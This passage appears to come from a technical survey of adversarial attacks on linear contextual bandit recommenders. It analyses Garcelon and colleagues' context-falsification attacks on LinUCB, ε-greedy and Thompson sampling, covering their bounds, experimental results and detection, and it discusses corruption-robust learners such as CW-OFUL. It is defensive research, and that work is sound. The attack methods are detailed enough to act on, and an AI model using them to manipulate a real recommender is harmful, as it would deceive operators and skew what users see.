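Garcelon and colleagues' theorem requires a white-box attacker that can intervene in any round, a known ν, and true contexts no longer than νL/2, where L is the greatest length the learner permits. The last condition ensures that stretched contexts stay within L. With probability at least 1 − Kδ, the number N of rounds in which LinUCB chooses an arm outside the target set is then at most

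32K² ( λ/α² + σ²d log( (λd + TL²α²)/(dλδ) ) )³.

This bound grows like the cube of log T, although the paper describes the attack cost as logarithmic. Neither rate matches the proof, which ends with the inequality

N ≤ 4 √(K N d ℓ) · B,

where ℓ = log(1 + α²TL²/(λd)) and B = S√λ/α + σ√(2 log(1/δ) + dℓ). Dividing both sides by √N and squaring gives

N ≤ 16 K d ℓ B².

B² grows like d log T, so the bound on N is of order K d² log² T. It is proportional to K instead of K², and log T is squared instead of cubed. The published version by Garcelon and colleagues also has the cube.

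A direct count confirms the square. Suppose LinUCB chooses a rival a when the true context is x. Because the stretched contexts are within the permitted length, the usual guarantee applies to the altered data, and a's ellipsoid contains θ_a/α with high probability. The best target's upper confidence bound is at least ν, so

ν ≤ UCB_a(x) ≤ ⟨θ_a, x⟩/α + 2β_a √(xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x) ≤ ν/2 + 2β_a √(xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x).

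Subtracting ν/2 and multiplying by α = 2/ν gives 1 ≤ 2β_a √(x̃ᵀ V_a⁻¹ x̃), where x̃ = αx is the context that LinUCB records. Squaring this and summing over rounds, as for Contextual ACE, gives

n_a ≤ 8 β_a² d log(1 + TL²/(dλ))

for each rival, provided λ ≥ L². This is again of order d² log² T. It has the same dependence on T as the gap-dependent regret bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove for a linear bandit without an attacker.

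The limit ν does not appear in this count. A smaller ν narrows the target's lead, but it also raises α, so LinUCB learns more from each attacked round. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the condition on length then requires shorter true contexts.

As T grows from ten thousand to a hundred million rounds, the cube of log T grows eightfold, while the square grows only fourfold. Like the printed bound for Contextual ACE, this formula fails when there is little noise. With ten arms, λ = 0.1, α = 5 and no noise, it gives a bound of about 0.0002 off-target choices.

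Garcelon and colleagues bound the attack cost by multiplying their bound on N by 2/ν. Their length condition gives a smaller factor, because it limits the cost of each attacked round to (2/ν − 1) · νL/2 = (1 − ν/2)L. The total cost is therefore less than L times the number of off-target choices. With L = 1 and ν = 0.4, the factor is 0.8 instead of 5.

### Results for three learners

Garcelon and colleagues tested ContextualConic on the same three data sources they had used for their reward attacks. They picked 30% of the arms at random as targets, gave the attacker the exact value of ν, and averaged the results of 20 runs of a million rounds each. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which each learner chose a target, first without the attack and then with it.

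| Learner | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9 / 98.6 | 26.6 / 98.4 | 31.1 / 99.6 |
| ε-greedy | 25.7 / 89.7 | 25.9 / 99.9 | 31.8 / 99.9 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 27.2 / 30.9 | 26.1 / 97.3 | 33.2 / 98.8 |

As the theory predicts, LinUCB seldom chose an arm outside the target set. It did so in about 14,500 of the million rounds on synthetic data, 16,400 on Jester and 3,900 on MovieLens. With the synthetic settings, α = 5 and S = 1, the printed bound is about 750,000 and the proof's last inequality gives about 390,000, both too loose to predict the actual number.

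The theorem does not cover the other two learners because the attacker can't reliably predict their random choices. The attack still worked well on both learners with the real data sets. On synthetic data, however, it barely increased how often linear Thompson sampling chose the target, and the attack cost grew linearly.

The attack still made linear Thompson sampling's recommendations worse, although it did not get the attacker's own arms chosen much more often. Garcelon and colleagues report linear regret for every attacked learner on every data set, including this one.

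The synthetic results all come from one randomly generated problem with ten arms and ten contexts. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the noise from the rewards but not the effect of using that particular problem, so we can't tell from the 31% how often linear Thompson sampling would resist the attack in general.

### How random choice disrupts the attack

For a given set of random draws, stretching the context doesn't change linear Thompson sampling's choice either. But the attacker doesn't know the draws. If it could copy the learner's random numbers, it could predict the choice exactly.

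Without them, it can make two kinds of mistake, one much worse than the other. In the earlier example, the target is worth 0.4, the rival is worth 0.9 and α = 5, with one feature and negligible regularization.

If the attacker expects the learner to pick a target arm and leaves the context unchanged, but the learner picks the rival, the rival gets an unaltered observation. This does little damage to the attack, because a stretched observation has 25 times the weight of an unaltered one in V_a. With 100 stretched observations and 10 unaltered ones, the rival's estimate is 0.183 instead of 0.18.

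Now suppose the attacker expects the rival and stretches the context, but the learner picks the target. The heavily weighted observation enters the target's data. With 100 honest observations and 10 stretched ones, the target's estimate is

0.4 × (100 + 5 × 10)/(100 + 25 × 10) ≈ 0.171.

This is below the rival's 0.18. Ten mistakes in 110 observations have cancelled the target's lead.

The problem can sustain itself because the attacker stretches every context as long as it expects the learner to choose a rival. Each time the learner tries a target instead, the target's estimate shrinks as well. If both estimates fall by similar factors, the target gains little on the rival, and the attacker has to keep stretching contexts. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that stretched contexts in the targets' data explain the result for linear Thompson sampling on synthetic data. They do not explain why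 the attack overcame the same problem on Jester and MovieLens.

The synthetic arms may have been too similar. The researchers drew the entries of each arm's vector from a folded normal distribution (the absolute value of a normal variable) in 30 dimensions. If these were standard normal variables and the later rescaling was a simple division, the arms' rewards in a given context vary by only about 17% around their average. With arms this close, small random differences between draws can change the choice of arm, and the attacker will often guess wrong.

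The ε-greedy learner is easier to predict because it almost always chooses the arm with the highest estimate, and stretching preserves that choice too. With the schedule from the reward experiments, ε = 1/√t, it chooses at random in only about 2,000 of a million rounds. Early mistakes can still matter, which may be why it reached only 89.7% on synthetic data.

Random choice also helped against a black-box attack on bandits that use neural networks. In *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Telikani and Gandomi (2026) report that the attack had a success rate of 66.0% against a Thompson-sampling learner, compared with 78.8% and 76.6% against two UCB-type learners.

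### Contexts that are already long

The condition that true contexts be no longer than νL/2 is demanding. With ν = 0.4, no user's context may exceed 20% of the permitted length L. If the lower limit is a click rate of 1%, so that ν = 0.01, no context may exceed 0.5% of L.

For longer contexts, Garcelon and colleagues clip the factor:

α(x) = min( 2/ν, L/‖x‖ ).

Clipping keeps every context within the limit but weakens the attack. For a user whose context has half the permitted length, the factor is at most 2. The rival that earns 0.9 then appears to earn 0.45, which is still more than the target's 0.4. If a user's context already has length L, the factor is 1 and the attack has no effect.

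Clipping also means that different users' contexts are scaled by different factors, a case the proof does not cover. Some of the rival's data then fit θ_a/5 and others fit θ_a/2, and in general no single vector fits both. The clipped contexts, which lead to the higher reward estimates, have the greatest permitted length and so carry the most weight in the regression.

An attacker could instead ignore the limit L on context length. LinUCB's radius β_a depends on L only through the square root of a logarithm, so somewhat longer contexts would barely change the calculations above. But an operator could detect the attack by checking context lengths. Ding and colleagues therefore require attacked contexts to obey the same length limit as unmodified ones. Garcelon and colleagues concede that clipping does not benefit the attacker, and that an attack beyond the limit might succeed only because it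 violates an assumption of the learning algorithm.

Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Garcelon and colleagues objected that the theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that true contexts are much shorter than attacked ones. The theorem therefore applies only when clipping never happens.

Only the experiments address longer contexts. In the synthetic problem, the researchers drew context lengths from a uniform distribution and set L to 1. Since ν is at most 1, the condition limits contexts to a length of at most 0.5, so at least about half of the contexts would be too long. LinUCB still chose a target in 98.6% of rounds.

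This problem was unusually favourable to a clipped attack. Ten random contexts in 30 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so one vector can fit all ten factors exactly. If the arms were also as similar as the calculation above suggests, a modest stretch was often enough to put a target ahead. Jester and MovieLens are better evidence because they have thousands of users and far fewer features than users. The attack on LinUCB succeeded on both datasets too.

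### What an operator could notice

ContextualConic does not alter rewards, so checks on rewards alone are of little use. A rival's average click rate still reflects real clicks, and a homogeneity test on its rewards would detect no forged values because there are none. Without clipping, a linear model also fits the rival's data well, with θ_a/α in place of θ_a.

The attack is easier to detect from the contexts. The attacker lengthens them only when LinUCB is about to choose a rival, so users who receive a rival appear to have contexts up to α times as long as those of similar users who receive a target. Clipping instead leaves many contexts with length exactly L. The attack would be obvious if some features had a fixed meaning. In the Yahoo test by Li and colleagues, for instance, a factor of 5 would change the constant feature from 1 to 5.

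An operator could also rescale every context to length 1 before the learner uses it. Since αx and x point in the same direction, the learner would receive the same vector with or without the attack. Rescaling loses nothing if the true contexts all have the same length, but if their lengths differ and affect the reward, it discards useful information and the linear model may no longer hold. Rescaling also does not protect against an attacker who changes the direction of the context.

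To run ContextualConic, the attacker must also be able to intercept any user's context before the learner receives it and have an up-to-date copy of LinUCB's state. Garcelon and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, since authentication and encryption generally protect the channels involved. They consider malware on a single user's device more plausible, but it would let the attacker control only that user's context.

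## Changing the context of a single user

In the separate-parameter model, Garcelon and colleagues also study an attacker who can falsify only one user's context. Whenever that user visits, the attacker replaces the true context x with x̃ = x + y and tries to make LinUCB choose the target arm in that same round. The attack that stretches every context affects only later rounds.

### The smallest change that works

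At each visit, the attacker looks for the shortest y that puts the target first:

minimize ‖y‖ subject to UCB_a(x + y) + ξ ≤ UCB_†(x + y) for every rival a.

UCB_† is the target's upper confidence bound, and ξ > 0 is a small margin that the attacker chooses.

This problem is not convex. An upper confidence bound is a maximum of linear functions of the context, so it is convex, but the constraint compares two such bounds. The contexts that satisfy it need not form a convex set. For example, if there is one feature and two arms, both with estimates of zero, and the bonus is 0.3|x̃| for the target and 0.1|x̃| for the other arm, the target leads by 0.2|x̃|. With ξ = 0.2, the contexts 1 and −1 both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint 0 does not. Solvers exist for constraints of this type, but Garcelon and colleagues consider them slow compared with convex methods.

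Like the attack on all contexts, this one requires an up-to-date copy of LinUCB's state, which malware on one computer would not normally have. Telikani and Gandomi's attack on neural bandits instead fits a substitute model to observed contexts and choices.

### When a solution exists

Let H be the convex hull of all the rivals' ellipsoids. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the problem has a solution if and only if some point of the target's ellipsoid lies outside H. (The hull test in the shared-parameter model concerned the arms' known feature vectors. This one concerns parameter vectors that LinUCB considers plausible.)

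Suppose first that a point θ of the target's ellipsoid lies outside H. Since H is closed, bounded and convex, a hyperplane separates it from θ. So there are a vector v of length 1 and numbers c₁ < c₂ such that

⟨φ, v⟩ ≤ c₁ for every φ in H, and ⟨θ, v⟩ ≥ c₂.

Because an upper confidence bound is a maximum over the arm's ellipsoid, the target arm's bound in context v is at least c₂, and every other arm's is at most c₁. Multiplying v by ξ/(c₂ − c₁) makes the target arm's bound exceed the others by at least ξ. The attacker can send the scaled vector as x̃.

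Now suppose that the target's whole ellipsoid lies inside H. Each of its points is then a weighted average θ = Σ w_i φ_i of points φ_i from the rivals' ellipsoids, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For any false context x̃,

⟨θ, x̃⟩ = Σ w_i ⟨φ_i, x̃⟩ ≤ the highest rival bound at x̃.

This holds for every θ in the target arm's ellipsoid, so no context can make the target's upper confidence bound exceed the highest bound among the other arms.

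If there are several target arms, the attacker only needs one of their ellipsoids to contain a point outside H, where H now covers the non-target arms.

The condition does not depend on the user's true context x, so an attacker that can promote an arm to one user in a given round can promote it to any user whose context it controls, although the size of the change needed may differ. This partly answers a doubt raised by a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Garcelon and colleagues about whether an attacker could change the choices for several users at once. The attacker solves a separate problem at each visit, but the false contexts accumulate in the learner's data and can affect later visits.

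The proof also limits how much the attacker has to change the context on one visit. It constructs a false context of length ξ/(c₂ − c₁), so the change has length at most ‖x‖ + ξ/(c₂ − c₁). LinUCB's choice depends only on the direction of the context, so the attacker can make ξ tiny. The change then never has to be much longer than the user's true context.

Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who edits logged rewards can make LinUCB choose any target arm in a given context, with a chosen margin, unless two conditions both hold. The context must be orthogonal to all past contexts of both the target and some rival arm, so that both estimates are zero whatever the rewards, and the rival's bonus plus the margin must exceed the target's bonus. Editing rewards moves the confidence ellipsoids, whereas an attacker who changes one user's context can only choose the direction in which LinUCB compares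 them.

### Two rivals and a target

Suppose the ellipsoids have shrunk to single points, and the two rival arms have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In context (x₁, x₂), their predicted rewards are x₁ and x₂.

A target at (0.5, 0.5) has a predicted reward of (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the rivals' rewards. An average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, so this target can never be strictly best.

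A target at (0.4, 0.4) lies off the line segment between the rivals, so the theorem guarantees a solution. In context (−1, −1), for instance, the target's predicted reward is −0.8 and each rival's is −1. The target wins when 0.4(x₁ + x₂) exceeds both x₁ and x₂, which requires both features to be negative and each to be less than 1.5 times the other in absolute value. For a user at (1, 0), the smallest changes that work move the context almost to zero. Moving it to (−0.01, −0.01), for example, is a change of size about 1.01.

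A target at (0.6, 0.6) lies on the other side of the segment and has the highest expected reward in ordinary positive contexts. At (1, 1), for example, its expected reward is 1.2, against 1 for the next best arm. To get it recommended to the user at (1, 0), the attacker must move the context a distance of about 0.55, to just beyond (0.69, 0.46).

Uncertainty about the target helps the attacker. In the earlier example with the target at (0.5, 0.5), suppose the target's point becomes a circle of radius 0.2 and each rival's becomes a circle of radius 0.05. The target's circle then sticks out of the hull. In context (1, 1), the target's upper confidence bound is 1.28 and each rival's is 1.07, so LinUCB chooses the target. But each time it does, it gains data on the target, which shrinks the target's circle in the direction the attacker used.

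### Limits on valid contexts

The theorem allows any perturbation, but real features have limits. If the features are page-view counts, they cannot be negative, and the attacker cannot promote the target at (0.4, 0.4) to any user. With point estimates and nonnegative features, a false context exists exactly when no weighted average of the rivals' vectors is at least as large as the target's vector in every feature. Here the average (0.5, 0.5) is larger in both features.

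If true mean rewards are always positive, an operator could also reject any context in which no arm has a positive predicted reward. The target must then beat a reward of zero as well as the other arms, so the zero vector acts as an additional rival. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies in the triangle with vertices (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so this check also blocks the attack.

The attacker may control only some of the features. If the first feature of the user at (1, 0) is fixed, promoting the target at (0.6, 0.6) requires raising the second feature to just over 0.67. This is a larger change than the 0.55 needed when the attacker controls both features. Promoting the target at (0.4, 0.4) is impossible.

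*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) uses the same geometry to study which items a user could get a recommender to show by changing their own ratings. The recommender predicts a rating as the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. If it shows only the top item, some user vector can reach an item when that item lies outside the convex hull of the others. (The paper's hull also contains the zero vector. This would wrongly exclude an item at (0.4, 0.4) when the others are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because user vectors can have negative entries.) A user who can change only a few ratings can move their vector in only a few directions, which may put more items out of reach.

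Dean and colleagues audited models of 10,681 films from MovieLens. Their test could guarantee that about 60% of the films were available to users who had rated fewer than 100 when the model had 16 features per film, and about 99% when it had 256 or 512. More features generally leave fewer items inside the hull. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) shows that one extra dimension can make every item reachable without reducing predictive accuracy, if users can act on a rich enough set of items. For example, an extra coordinate can give all item vectors the same length, and no point on a sphere lies in the hull of other points on it. Making more items reachable gives users, and anyone who can falsify their data, more control over what the users see.

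### A convex version, and random learners

To get a convex problem, Garcelon and colleagues replace the target's upper confidence bound with its estimated reward:

UCB_a(x + y) + ξ ≤ ⟨θ̂_†, x + y⟩ for every rival a.

The right-hand side is now linear, so this is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Any solution also works against LinUCB, because the target's upper confidence bound is at least its estimate. However, the relaxed problem leaves out the target's bonus, so it has a solution only if the centre of the target's ellipsoid lies outside H, and it may require a larger change to the context than the full problem. In the example with circles, the centre (0.5, 0.5) lies between the rivals, so the relaxed problem has no solution although the full one does.

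Any point of the target's ellipsoid, not only the centre, gives a lower bound on UCB_† and hence a convex problem. An attacker could solve the problem for many points and keep the solution that changes the context least.

The ε-greedy learner is easier to attack because it uses no bonuses. The attacker only has to make the target's estimated reward the highest. This requirement can be written as linear constraints, so the attacker can compute the attack by solving a quadratic program. The learner then chooses the target except in some of the rare rounds when it picks an arm at random.

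Against linear Thompson sampling, the attacker cannot guarantee a choice. It instead requires the target to win with probability at least 1 − δ. The exact probability has no convenient formula, so Garcelon and colleagues allow each of the K − 1 rivals a probability of at most δ/(K − 1) of beating the target or coming within ξ of it. The chance that any rival does so is then at most δ. The difference between two arms' sampled rewards follows a normal distribution, which turns the requirement into

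⟨θ̂_† − θ̂_a, x̃⟩ ≥ ξ + z υ √( x̃ᵀ (V_a⁻¹ + V_†⁻¹) x̃ ) for every rival a.

Here υ scales the learner's random draws, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ/(K − 1). This is again a second-order cone program. With δ = 0.05, z is about 2.5 for 10 arms, 3.0 for 40 and 4.2 for 3,794, so the margin required for the target arm grows with the number of arms.

Uncertainty about the target helps the attacker under LinUCB, because a wide ellipsoid raises the target's upper confidence bound. Under Thompson sampling it hurts the attacker, because the target's draws vary more and it is harder to make the target win reliably. Suppose the target is at (0.6, 0.6) and every arm's draws have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each feature. In context (1, 1), the target leads by 0.2 and needs a lead of 0.196 to win with 95% probability. Only contexts very close to that direction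 work, so the attacker has to move the user about 0.7 from (1, 0) instead of 0.55.

### Paying at every visit

Each false context changes LinUCB's choice for only one visit, so the attacker must change the context at every visit. If the user accounts for a fixed share of all rounds, the total attack cost grows linearly with T. Because success requires sublinear cost, the attack does not count as successful even if it works every time. The total can still be small if the user appears rarely. If users were drawn uniformly, each of the 162,539 MovieLens users would appear about six times in a million rounds.

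Could the attacker lower the rivals' estimates once and for all by stretching this user's context? Other users' data would usually prevent it. In the earlier one-feature example, with a rival that earns 0.9 and a stretch factor of 5, suppose the attacked user makes up 1% of the rival's data. The rival's estimate then falls only to

0.9 × (99 + 5)/(99 + 25) ≈ 0.75.

A target that earns 0.4 is still far behind. Stretching could work if other users' contexts carried almost no information about this user's direction.

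A successful visit also adds a record to the target's data that pairs the false context with the true user's reward. In the example, the target at (0.6, 0.6) earns 0.6 from the user at (1, 0). But in the false context that requires the smallest change, (0.69, 0.46), the target's true vector predicts 0.69. Repeated records like this lower the target's estimate in that direction until the algorithm chooses a rival there. An attacker who knows the target's vector can avoid this by sending (0.59, 0.41), for which the target's predicted reward is exactly 0.6 and the best rival's is 0.59. This increases the size of the change only to 0.58.

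Because of these records, the theorem guarantees a solution only for the current round. The paper's bound on how often the condition fails holds only when nobody is attacking. Suppose the target is truly the best arm by at least 0.1 for a tenth of all visits. When the condition fails, LinUCB cannot choose the target in any context, so the round adds at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to its expected regret. If total regret over a million rounds is at most 500, the condition fails in at most 50,000 of them. Under attack, the target's true vector may lie outside its ellipsoid, so this argument no longer holds.

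### Results over 40 runs

Garcelon and colleagues tested the attack on the same three data sources, with 40 runs of a million rounds for each combination of learner and attack. In each run, they picked a user at random and targeted the arm with the lowest expected reward for that user. They drew each round's context uniformly from 100 possible contexts, so the attacked user made about 10,000 visits. The table shows the percentage of these visits in which the learner chose the target arm.

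| Learner and attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, no attack | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| LinUCB, relaxed problem | 13.76 | 97.81 | 4.09 |
| LinUCB, full problem | 88.30 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| ε-greedy, no attack | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| ε-greedy, exact attack | 99.98 | 99.95 | 99.97 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, no attack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Linear Thompson sampling, relaxed problem | 18.21 | 80.48 | 5.56 |

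The full attack on LinUCB worked almost always on the real data sets and in 88% of visits on synthetic data. The attacker may have missed a solution in some of the remaining 12%, because the attack used a local search method, which can fail on a nonconvex problem.

The relaxed attack did far worse on two of the three data sources. LinUCB always chooses the target when the attacker finds a solution, so the relaxed problem apparently had a solution in only about 14% of visits on synthetic data and 4% on MovieLens. For Thompson sampling on Jester, a solution gives the attacker at least a 95% chance of success, so the overall success rate of 80% means the attacker had a solution in at most about 85% of visits.

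The total cost grew linearly on all three data sources. It was lower for the full attack on LinUCB than for the relaxed one. It was highest for Thompson sampling because of the required 95% probability.

### Does the hull explain the failures?

Garcelon and colleagues attribute the relaxed attack's success on Jester to the dataset's geometry. They report that 5% of Jester's true arm vectors lie in the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and an average of 20% for the synthetic problems.

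An increase from 5% to 8% in the share of arms inside the hull can hardly explain a drop in the success rate from 98% to 4%. The ε-greedy results also count against this explanation, because the attack on ε-greedy depends only on whether the target's point estimate lies in the hull of the rivals' estimates, and it succeeded in over 99.9% of visits everywhere.

The shares don't matter in any case, because the experiments used the worst arm for the user's context x as the target. Barring ties, that arm is the best one for −x, since reversing the context reverses the ranking, so it can't lie in the hull of the other arms.

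The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the synthetic problems, which had 10 arms in 30 dimensions. Nine points span at most an eight-dimensional flat surface, and a tenth point drawn from a continuous distribution falls on it with probability zero. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about data sets with fewer points than dimensions. Even having many more points than dimensions may not be enough. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. In high dimensions, a new point is likely to fall in the convex hull of the others only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them, or roughly 1,100 for 30 dimensions. The 20% may come from a different set-up or an error in the calculation.

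The rivals' bonuses are a more likely cause of the failures. They are the main obstacle that the relaxed attack on LinUCB faces and the attack on ε-greedy does not. In context −x, the target leads the next arm only by the gap between the two worst arms for this user, while each rival keeps the same bonus as in context x. MovieLens has 3,794 films, so this gap is probably tiny. Each film also gets only about 264 rounds on average, compared with 25,000 for each of Jester's 40 jokes, so the bonuses stay large. The full attack can still succeed on MovieLens because the target has a large bonus too.

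This account fits the synthetic results less well. Ten arms get 100,000 rounds each on average, which should make the bonuses small, although LinUCB may rarely choose arms that are never best. Chance may also explain some of the difference between 14% and 4%. Each percentage averages over only 40 combinations of user and target, so a difference that large could easily arise by luck if success depends mainly on the combination.

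## Algorithms that limit the damage from corrupted rewards

Unlike LinUCB, a robust learner allows for some tampering with rewards. Its regret bound depends on a corruption budget C, the total corruption that the guarantee covers. Regret is still measured with true rewards, so a learner that keeps choosing a bad arm has high regret even if the forged rewards make that arm look good. Rates in this section omit constants, and they omit logarithmic factors unless a logarithm is shown.

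### Two adversaries and two budgets

The meaning of C depends on when the adversary acts. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare two cases. A weak adversary fixes its changes before it sees which arm the learner chooses. In round t it plans a change ε_t(a) to the reward of each arm a, and its budget counts the largest planned change:

C_weak = Σ max over a of |ε_t(a)|.

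A strong adversary acts after the choice, and its budget counts only the change it actually makes:

C = Σ |ε_t(a_t)|.

The attackers on rewards in earlier sections are strong adversaries, and C is the same quantity as their attack cost.

The two budgets can differ greatly for the same attack. Suppose Contextual ACE lowers a rival's mean reward from 0.5 to 0 over a million rounds, and the learner chooses that rival 2,500 times. Ignoring noise, C is 1,250. But the attacker was ready to lower the rival's reward in every round, so C_weak is 500,000. A guarantee that depends on C_weak is of little use against this attack. C never exceeds C_weak, so any regret bound in terms of C also holds with C_weak in its place.

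The best possible dependence on a known C is dC, where d is the number of features. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues prove this in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) with an example. There are ten arms with orthogonal feature vectors, and rewards have no noise. One arm earns 1 and the others earn 0. An attacker with a budget of 100 changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first 100 times the learner tries it. In 500 rounds, the learner can try at most five arms 100 times or more. If the good arm is one of the other five, every reward the learner has seen is 0, and it has lost more than 400 in reward.

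LinUCB with the wider confidence radius mentioned earlier does much worse than this, with regret of order d√T + dC√T. With ten features, C = 100 and a million rounds, the second term equals the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. In two better algorithms, the corruption adds to the regret but is not multiplied by √T.

### Phased elimination with wider margins

Bogunovic and colleagues designed Robust Phased Elimination, the second learner that Wang and colleagues target with their two-stage attack. The algorithm works in the shared-parameter model with a fixed, finite set of arms. Each phase has five steps.

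1. Among the arms still in play, the learner selects a small set to test. It decides how often to play each one so that the data will give a good estimate for every remaining arm.
2. It plays the selected arms that many times, with a minimum number of plays for each.
3. It averages each arm's rewards and fits θ to the averages from this phase alone.
4. It discards every arm whose estimated reward falls short of the best estimate by more than a margin.
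5. It doubles the phase length and starts again.

The margin is

2√( (4d/m) log(1/δ) ) + 2Cm₀√(8d) / m,

where m sets the length of the phase and m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18) limits how many arms the learner tests. The first term allows for noise, and the second allows for corruption.

To see why the second term can shrink like 1/m, suppose there are two arms and no noise, and the learner plays each arm n times in a phase. An attacker with budget C can shift an average by at most C/n, so a margin of 2C/n is enough to keep the best arm. An arm that survives is at most 4C/n worse than the best. In the next phase the learner plays it 2n times and loses at most 8C, whatever n is. There are about log₂ T phases, so the total loss from corruption is of order C log T. With d features and K arms, the regret is of order

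√(dT log(K/δ)) + d^(3/2) C log T.

Because the learner uses only the current phase's rewards, corrupted rewards from earlier phases do not affect its estimate. They can do lasting harm only if they have already caused the learner to discard a good arm.

The constants are too large for practical use. The largest possible difference between two mean rewards in this setting is 2. With d = 10 and C = 100, the margin stays above 2 until m reaches about 670,000. With accurate estimates, the learner could not discard any arm in its first million rounds. Bogunovic and colleagues used much smaller constants in their experiments.

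One experiment had 50 arms, five features, 40,000 rounds and an attack budget of 150, which was not given to the robust learner. By the end, the robust learner's average regret over ten runs was similar to that of LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling. In the two worst runs, however, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling grew linearly, while the robust learner's levelled off.

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that most earlier robust algorithms eliminated arms, which doesn't work when the available feature vectors change from round to round. Phased elimination needs to play the same arms repeatedly, and a recommender can't replay the same vector 500 times if each new user brings different ones.

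### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He and colleagues allow the feature vectors to change in every round. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, is a version of LinUCB for the shared-parameter model that weights its observations. After choosing an arm with feature vector z, the learner computes how uncertain it is about that direction,

u = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z),

and records the observation with weight

w = min(1, α/u).

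The threshold α is a positive constant. The regression becomes

V = λI + Σ w_s z_s z_sᵀ,  b = Σ w_s r_s z_s,  θ̂ = V⁻¹b,

and the learner again picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound.

The weight does not depend on the reward, so the algorithm makes no attempt to recognize forgeries. It limits how much damage any single reward could do if it were forged. Relative to the shape of the confidence ellipsoid, changing one reward by c moves the estimate by at most |c|wu, which is at most α|c|. Later observations only enlarge V, so this limit continues to hold. All the changes together move the estimate by at most αC, and the learner adds that amount to its confidence radius:

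β = σ√( d log((1 + TL²/λ)/δ) ) + S√λ + αC.

Here σ is the noise scale, and L and S bound the lengths of the feature vectors and of θ*, as before.

For example, let λ = 1 and α = 0.1, and suppose an attacker erases one click, changing a reward from 1 to 0. The table compares a direction with no data, where V is 1, with a well-explored direction, where V is 100. In each case, the feature vector has length 1 and points in that direction.

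| | No data yet | Well explored |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty u | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weight w | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shift in estimated reward, ordinary regression | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Shift in estimated reward, weighted regression | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Shift relative to the new uncertainty, ordinary regression | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Shift relative to the new uncertainty, weighted regression | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Without weights, the forgery does most harm where the learner knows least. With weights, its effect relative to the remaining uncertainty never exceeds 0.1.

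The price is slower learning. In the example, V needs about 180 observations to grow from 1 to 100, compared with 99 in ordinary regression. He and colleagues show that the uncertainties u of all the down-weighted observations add up to at most about d/α. The radius β is of order √d, so these rounds contribute about d^(3/2)/α to the regret. Setting α to (σ√d + S√λ)/C keeps the extra term αC in the radius no larger than the terms already there, and turns this contribution into dC. The total regret is then of order

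d√T + dC.

Both terms match known lower bounds. With ten features, C = 100 and a million rounds, the terms are 10,000 and 1,000. If the best arm always beats every other arm by at least a fixed gap Δ, the regret is only of order d²/Δ + dC.

With the block vectors described earlier, CW-OFUL also covers the separate-parameter model, but both terms are then K times as large.

### Why attacks can still succeed

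Contextual ACE works against every no-regret learner, including CW-OFUL. This is consistent with CW-OFUL's guarantee, which holds only up to a corruption budget C̄ that the operator chooses in advance. The attacker can succeed by exceeding C̄.

Setting C̄ higher also forces the attacker to corrupt the rewards more. The total corruption Contextual ACE needs is at most about the learner's regret on the forged rewards, divided by the target's lead. For CW-OFUL in the separate-parameter model, this regret is at most of order Kd(√T + C̄). If the target is truly worse than the best arm by a fixed amount, the total corruption must also exceed C̄. Otherwise the learner's regret would be sublinear, and it could not choose the target almost every time.

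With C̄ = √T, a successful attack needs total corruption above √T, whereas an attacker can defeat LinUCB with corruption of order log² T. With C̄ = T^0.9, the attack needs more than T^0.9, but the total is still sublinear. An attacker can defeat the learner with a sublinear budget larger than whatever sublinear C̄ the operator chooses. In the separate-parameter model, a robust algorithm can therefore increase the corruption an attack needs but can't rule out successful attacks on arms with positive rewards.

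### When the budget is unknown

Operators rarely know how much an attacker will corrupt the rewards, so to use CW-OFUL they have to guess an upper bound C̄ on the total corruption C. If C is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄. Setting C̄ to √T is a natural choice because it keeps this bound at order d√T. If C exceeds C̄, He and colleagues guarantee nothing better than linear regret.

Errors in the linear model count toward the same budget. If the model's predictions are off by 0.01 in every round, the errors add up to 10,000 over a million rounds, ten times the √T budget of 1,000. An operator who expects such errors needs a larger C̄ even without an attacker.

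Bogunovic and colleagues handle an unknown budget by assuming a large one in early phases and lowering it later. This makes an early attack a poor strategy, so in their experiment the attacker waited for the first phase in which the assumed budget was smaller than the true budget C. The attacker can then get the best arm discarded. However, the phase length m is large by then, so the arm that replaces the best one can be worse by only about C/m. At most about Cm rounds remain, so the extra regret is of order C², and this version has sublinear regret only if C grows more slowly than √T.

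No algorithm can avoid this limit without accepting higher regret on clean data. Consider a learner whose regret on clean data is at most R, and two possible worlds, each with two arms and no noise.

- In the first world, arm 1 earns 1/4 and arm 2 earns 1/8. Each play of arm 2 loses 1/8, so the learner plays it at most 8R times.
- In the second world, arm 1 earns 1/4 and arm 2 earns 3/8, but an attacker lowers arm 2's reward to 1/8 whenever the learner plays it.

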